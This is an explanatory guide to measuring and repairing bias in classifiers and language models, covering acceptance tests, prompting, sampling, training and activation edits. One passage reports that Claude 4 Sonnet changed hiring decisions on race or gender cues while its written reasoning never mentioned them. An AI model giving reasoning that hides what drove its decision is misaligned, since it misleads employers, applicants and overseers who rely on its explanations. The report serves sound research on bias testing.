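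A measure of equality can hide worse predictions, as Surana's comment filter shows. Under ordinary training, its probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on comments that mentioned no identity group and by 4 to 14 points on comments that did. Group DRO removed the difference mainly by raising the error on comments that mentioned no group to about 12 points.

A team can guard against levelling down with a no-harm rule, which says that the repair must not raise any group's error. The rule suits diagnosis and speech recognition, because a correct result for one person doesn't prevent a correct result for another. It is too strict when places are limited. If a firm has 20 interviews to give and its tool has been wrongly favouring men, fairer selection will give some of those interviews to women, and the men who lose them were not entitled to the advantage.

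### An acceptance test

Suppose a team has repaired a diagnostic model and set aside data from 5,000 people that it used neither to train the model nor to choose the repair. This separation matters because validation results can be misleading. In Tan and colleagues' study, last-layer retraining seemed to help both groups on all seven validation sets but helped both on only two of the test sets.

Before looking at the results, the team sets two conditions. The minority's error must fall, and the majority's must not rise by more than 1 point. In both cases the whole 95% confidence interval has to meet the condition. The team then runs the old and new models on the same people:

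| | Majority (4,500) | Minority (500) | Everyone (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors before | 360 (8.0%) | 100 (20.0%) | 460 (9.2%) |
| Errors after | 387 (8.6%) | 70 (14.0%) | 457 (9.1%) |
| Old mistakes fixed | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| New mistakes made | 117 | 15 | 132 |
| Change in error | +0.6 points | −6.0 points | −0.1 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.0 to +1.2 | −9.0 to −3.0 | −0.7 to +0.6 |

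Because both models judged the same people, the uncertainty depends mainly on the cases where they disagree. With f mistakes fixed and m new ones among n people, the standard error of the change is

√[f + m − (f − m)²/n] ÷ n

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For the minority, that is √(60 − 1.8) ÷ 500, or 1.5 points.

The repair meets the first condition, helping the minority, but has not been shown to meet the second, the limit on harm to everyone else, because the majority's error may have risen by as much as 1.2 points. If the measured increase stayed at 0.6 points, the team would need about 11,000 majority cases to show that the true increase was below 1 point. The team should also count missed illnesses and false alarms separately, and train both versions with several seeds to check that the minority's error falls in every pair.

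## Repairing a language model

Unlike a hospital with its own risk score, a company that builds a product on someone else's chatbot usually can't retrain the model. It can change the prompt, the settings and how its own software uses the answers. The chatbot's developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can also change the training text, the tuning and the model's internal numerical values. Repairs that leave the model unchanged are inexpensive and take effect at once, but some stop working when the task becomes more realistic.

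### Telling a model not to discriminate

The simplest repair is to instruct the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on hiring. The models read applications that differed only in signs of race and gender, such as the applicant's name, and decided whom to interview. When the prompt was short, the instructions almost eliminated the gaps in interview rates.

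The researchers then made the prompt more like one an employer would write by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before deciding removed their gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back.

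Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Meta's page includes phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted them. Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem either. On 63 résumés, changing the applicant's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, yet race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. An employer therefore has to test the complete prompt it will run.

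Asking a model to reconsider its answer is also unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tried this on Llama 3 8B and measured how far the model's existing bias carried over into its answers. The carry-over shrank for nationality and physical appearance, stayed the same for age and religion, and grew for sexual orientation.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If a model keeps giving the same answer, a user can try verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five stories instead of one, with a probability for each, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Always taking the most probable story would bring back the repetition. If the probabilities are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the user draws a random number from 1 to 100, and 1 to 40 selects the first story, 41 to 70 the second, and so on.

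Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke would therefore get the same joke every time, but a request for several jokes with probabilities would get a set resembling the range in the pretraining text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities closely followed how often each state's name appeared in a public collection of training text. When they asked only for a state, the model kept naming California and Texas.

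They also had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the improvement, and asking for probabilities as well added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found something similar for simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities, while Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more variety and that the basic version of the method lowered quality, mostly in smaller models.

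None of these tests counted social groups. Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it would only restore the pretraining distribution. If General castes are 82% of the characters in a model's training text, they would still be 82% of the characters in its stories. A group with a 3% share is also unlikely to appear among only five answers. Requesting only answers with probabilities below 10% brings in rare cases but makes common ones too rare.

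### Letting a program make the draw

Verbalized sampling relies on tuned models being able to describe a probability distribution even when their own choices don't follow it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. When they asked it to describe the outcomes in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

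The same thing happened with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered as a series of invented respondents, 46% of its answers on average would have had to change to match the real results. When it estimated the results directly, the figure was 22%. Shuffling the options and rewording the question for each invented respondent reduced the error by about a fifth, but a single estimate was still much more accurate.

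A deployer who wants particular groups to appear at particular rates should not rely on the model to pick them at random. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), ten of eleven models failed to sample correctly from any of 15 probability distributions when asked for one value at a time. The researchers also asked six models to describe people in coats, with gender and race matching US census shares, and the models systematically missed those targets. Zhao and colleagues recommend sampling with an external tool. For example, a short program can pick "a Hispanic woman" with the chosen probability and put those words in the prompt. This controls how often each group appears, but not how the model portrays it.

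Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* offers a way to do without the tool. The model first writes a random string, then calculates its choice from it. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the results came close to true random sampling. Such a calculation can work even though models are poor at randomness. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. If ten such flips were independent, the number of heads would be even with a probability of

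(1 + 0.7<sup>10</sup>) ÷ 2 = 51.4%

so "even or odd" would be almost a fair coin. A model's successive choices are not fully independent, however, and Jang and colleagues got poor results when they had GPT-4o follow a sampling procedure step by step. A deployer who uses this method should count the outcomes.

### Training a model to sample what it states

Developers can also train a model to produce the shares it is given. In September 2026, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The obvious score, how well the whole group matches the target, teaches the model nothing. Every answer gets the same score, so none is above average. The researchers instead gave each answer its own reward:

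reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 90% "his" and 10% "her", and a group of 64 answers contains 63 "his" and one "her". The "her" gets a reward of 2 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.20, and each "his" gets 2 × (0.90 − 62/63) = −0.17. Training then makes "her" more likely until the shares match the target. The size of the reward matters for rare answers, because if the reward depended only on whether an answer was too rare or too common, an answer with a target of 0.1% would end up at about 1.1%.

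The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on types of distributions it had not seen in training. An error of 0 means it sampled perfectly.

| Method | Sampling error | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
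| Training with cross-entropy | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training with the new reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Verbalized sampling helped little here because the probabilities the small model wrote were as wrong as its choices. A user should therefore check that a model can write a known distribution correctly before relying on the method.

A separate training run removed 80% to 92% of the error on questions about public opinion in different countries and on drawing coloured balls from an urn. It also removed 61% to 72% of the error on a task the model had not seen, involving the book preferences of demographic groups, though the model's general knowledge score fell by 2.1 points. Arabi and colleagues tested only tasks with a limited set of possible answers, unlike writing a whole story. Someone also still has to decide what the target shares should be.

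### Changing the training text

If a model has learned a skew from its training text, the developer can change the text. In the engineer example, 900 sentences continue with "his" and 100 with "her". Adding a copy of every sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 1,000 of each. To reach 70/30, the developer can swap the pronoun in 200 of the 900 "his" sentences without adding copies.

Swapping gendered pronouns in the text used late in pretraining lowered the stereotype scores of the Pythia models, but a crude swap produces falsehoods, such as men giving birth or a woman elected pope. A better program has to detect these cases, change names and titles along with pronouns, and correct adjectives and verbs in languages that mark gender. Swapping works even less well for religion or caste. For example, replacing "mosque" with "church" doesn't turn a story about a Muslim wedding into one about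 a Christian wedding.

For those groups, the developer can give more weight to good existing text by and about them, or commission more. People from each group should read a sample first, because automatically collected text may be full of caricatures. Decoding at a low temperature can partly undo the repair by making the patterns that are still most common appear even more often in the output. Fine-tuning on real survey answers is a more direct way to match a population's opinions than rewriting the pretraining text.

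### Labelling text so that variety survives tuning

Tuning teaches a model how to answer a request, but it also teaches the narrow range of subjects in the example answers. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separated the two with labels:

1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to passages, such as their topic, location and the people in them. The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the text.
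2. During tuning, the example answers have tags too, but the tags are left out of the loss. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags without learning to prefer the tags in the examples.
3. When someone makes a request, the model writes tags first and then an answer to fit them.

The researchers measured how much stories varied in their setting, main character's name, cultural context and five other features. A model with 2.5 billion adjustable values scored 8.56 before tuning, 6.88 after ordinary tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore prevented about 85% of the loss in variety. Average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was almost the same, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%.

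The method needs tags from the start of pretraining. Adding them only during tuning left variety close to its ordinary level, so a company that downloads a finished model can't use this repair. Springer and colleagues did not count social groups. The tags also preserve the majority pattern in the pretraining text along with its variety. In principle, a developer could correct that pattern by choosing some tags, such as location, from a different distribution.

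### Editing the model's internal values

Karvonen and Marks tried a repair that doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction for race. They did the same for gender. While the model was reading applications, they changed each list v to

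v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v·u is the list's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 3 along the direction and texts about the other average 1, then b is 2, and every word in every résumé moves to position 2. The other information in the list stays the same.

In the four open-weight models tested, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university such as Howard, although the researchers had found the direction using a separate set of invented cases. The edit lowered scores on general knowledge by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B.

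The tests covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women. The edit also requires access to the model's internals. It suits a screening tool, where race should never affect the decision, but in a general assistant it could remove information needed to answer questions about medicine or history.

Changing a few neurons, the individual numbers that make up a model's internal state, seems less dependable. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three models for neurons that respond to race and ethnicity. They then had the models guess patients' race from clinical notes that gave only indirect cues, such as the patient's language. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian.

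The researchers reversed and amplified neurons linked to explicit words for the group that a model predicted too often. This corrected all of Qwen's main errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Changing neurons linked to countries and languages left more of the bias in place. Stronger edits made the models unstable, and at the highest setting 63% of Qwen's answers named no race.

These percentages come from notes the models had misread, so they don't show how many correct answers the edit would make wrong. Hu and colleagues also didn't test diagnosis or treatment. They conclude that information about race is spread across many parts of a model. That may explain why shifting a whole direction in every layer worked better for Karvonen and Marks, though the two studies used different tasks.

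### Over-correction

In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi period. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The tuning made sense for a prompt such as "a doctor", but it made some historical images inaccurate.

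*When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*, an article by Maier (2026), describes a text study by Raluca Alexandra Fulgu and Valerio Capraro. They showed GPT models childlike sentences about dolls, football and similar subjects and asked who might have written them. A score of 0 means that the model always chose the stereotypical gender, and 1 means that it always chose the opposite:

| Model | Sentences stereotypical of girls | Sentences stereotypical of boys |
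|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models attributed masculine sentences, such as one about loving football, to female writers far more often than they attributed feminine sentences, such as one about loving dolls, to male writers. This asymmetry shrank with each model. GPT-4o attributed masculine sentences to female writers only about a quarter of the time, so Maier overstates the result in writing that the models did so consistently.

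Fulgu and Capraro also asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to harass someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, it answered 1 every time when the victim was a woman and averaged 3.3 when the victim was a man. Its average for sacrificing a person's life was 3.6. Its answer about harassing a woman conflicted with how it ranked such acts when gender was not mentioned, with harassment as the least serious and killing as the most serious.

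The two researchers suspect that tuning for inclusivity caused these asymmetries. That is plausible, but all three models were finished products, and confirming it would require comparing them with copies from before tuning. It is also unclear whether tuning caused the gaps in favour of Black and female applicants that Karvonen and Marks found in 2025. Whatever the cause, an applicant who loses an interview because of a white-sounding name has been treated unfairly, so tests should measure gaps in both directions.

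### When a model should note a difference

A model that treats every group alike will sometimes be wrong. In the United States, for example, compulsory military service has applied only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 counted any difference in how a model treats groups as a fault. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have a right answer that distinguishes between two groups.

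They score a model in two ways:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was called for)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing between groups and 1,000 that don't. A model correctly distinguishes in 600 of the first kind and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of the second. It scores 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% on the first measure and 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 75% on the second. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0% on the first measure. A model that always distinguished between groups, and did so correctly whenever a distinction was needed, would score 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second.

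The questions about law and statistics have answers that anyone can check, but others depend on values. For example, the test counts "yes" as the correct answer to whether there should be more effort to recruit Black management analysts, and many people would disagree. The researchers acknowledge this and advise against averaging scores from the two kinds of question. A developer can use the factual questions to test accuracy, but has to openly defend the values behind the others.

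Prompting may help models that ignore relevant differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models first decide whether a question called for a distinction and then answer it. This gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But a model can raise that score just by making more distinctions, so the result has to be read alongside contextual awareness. All four tests concerned values, and telling a model the right answer to the first step sometimes failed to improve its final answer.

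Whether a difference between groups matters depends on the request. A law, a historical fact or a medical reference range can make a person's group relevant, and a model that ignores it gives a wrong answer. The name on a résumé cannot make the applicant's group relevant. If someone asks for a picture of a doctor, neither accuracy nor equal treatment determines who should appear, so the developer has to choose a reference distribution for the images.

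### What developers publish

Leading developers' own documents contain more information about bias scores than about which repairs work. Comparisons with the previous model, like the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, help deployers decide whether to upgrade, but a stable score can't show which part of training kept it stable.

Research papers describe repairs in more detail. Several researchers behind the tagging method work at Apple, and Marks works at Anthropic. Their papers report experimental results, which are not evidence that either company uses the methods in its products. A deployer who needs to know should ask the vendor what it changed to reduce bias and how the changes affected other groups.

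### An order of attempts

It makes sense to start with repairs that need few resources and are easy to reverse, and to stop at the first one that passes its check. A team that has already traced the bias to one stage can skip repairs that act on other stages.

| Repair | Who can make it | Check before keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | Any user | Swap the group in real cases, using the complete prompt |
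| Ask for several answers with probabilities, or let a program choose the group | Any user; a deployer for the program | Count groups in about 1,000 outputs, read a sample for stereotypes, and try requests where history or law settles who should appear |
| Fine-tune on answers from the right population, or train the model to match stated shares | Anyone who can tune the model | Repeat the counts for each small group, and test general ability |
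| Edit the activations | Anyone with the model's internal values | Swap indirect cues such as colleges, and ask questions where the group matters |
| Rebalance or label the pretraining text | The developer | Compare with a model trained without the change, using several seeds |

After each repair, the team should also run a test that was not used to design the repair and that covers groups the repair did not target. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes models tuned to reduce gender bias. Their overall results improved, but they did worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), repairs aimed at other kinds of bias had their largest side effects on religious bias, some helpful and some harmful.

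For a hiring tool, the reserved test could use another employer's prompt and résumés that nobody looked at during the repair. Suppose the team will accept a racial gap of at most 2 percentage points in either direction, and it tests 2,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. In 70 pairs only the Black applicant gets an interview, and in 50 only the white applicant does. The gap is 1 point in favour of Black applicants, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 2.1. The repair narrowly fails because the interval extends past 2 points, so the team needs either more pairs or a better repair. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone edits the prompt, since a paragraph about company culture brought the bias back in models that had passed.
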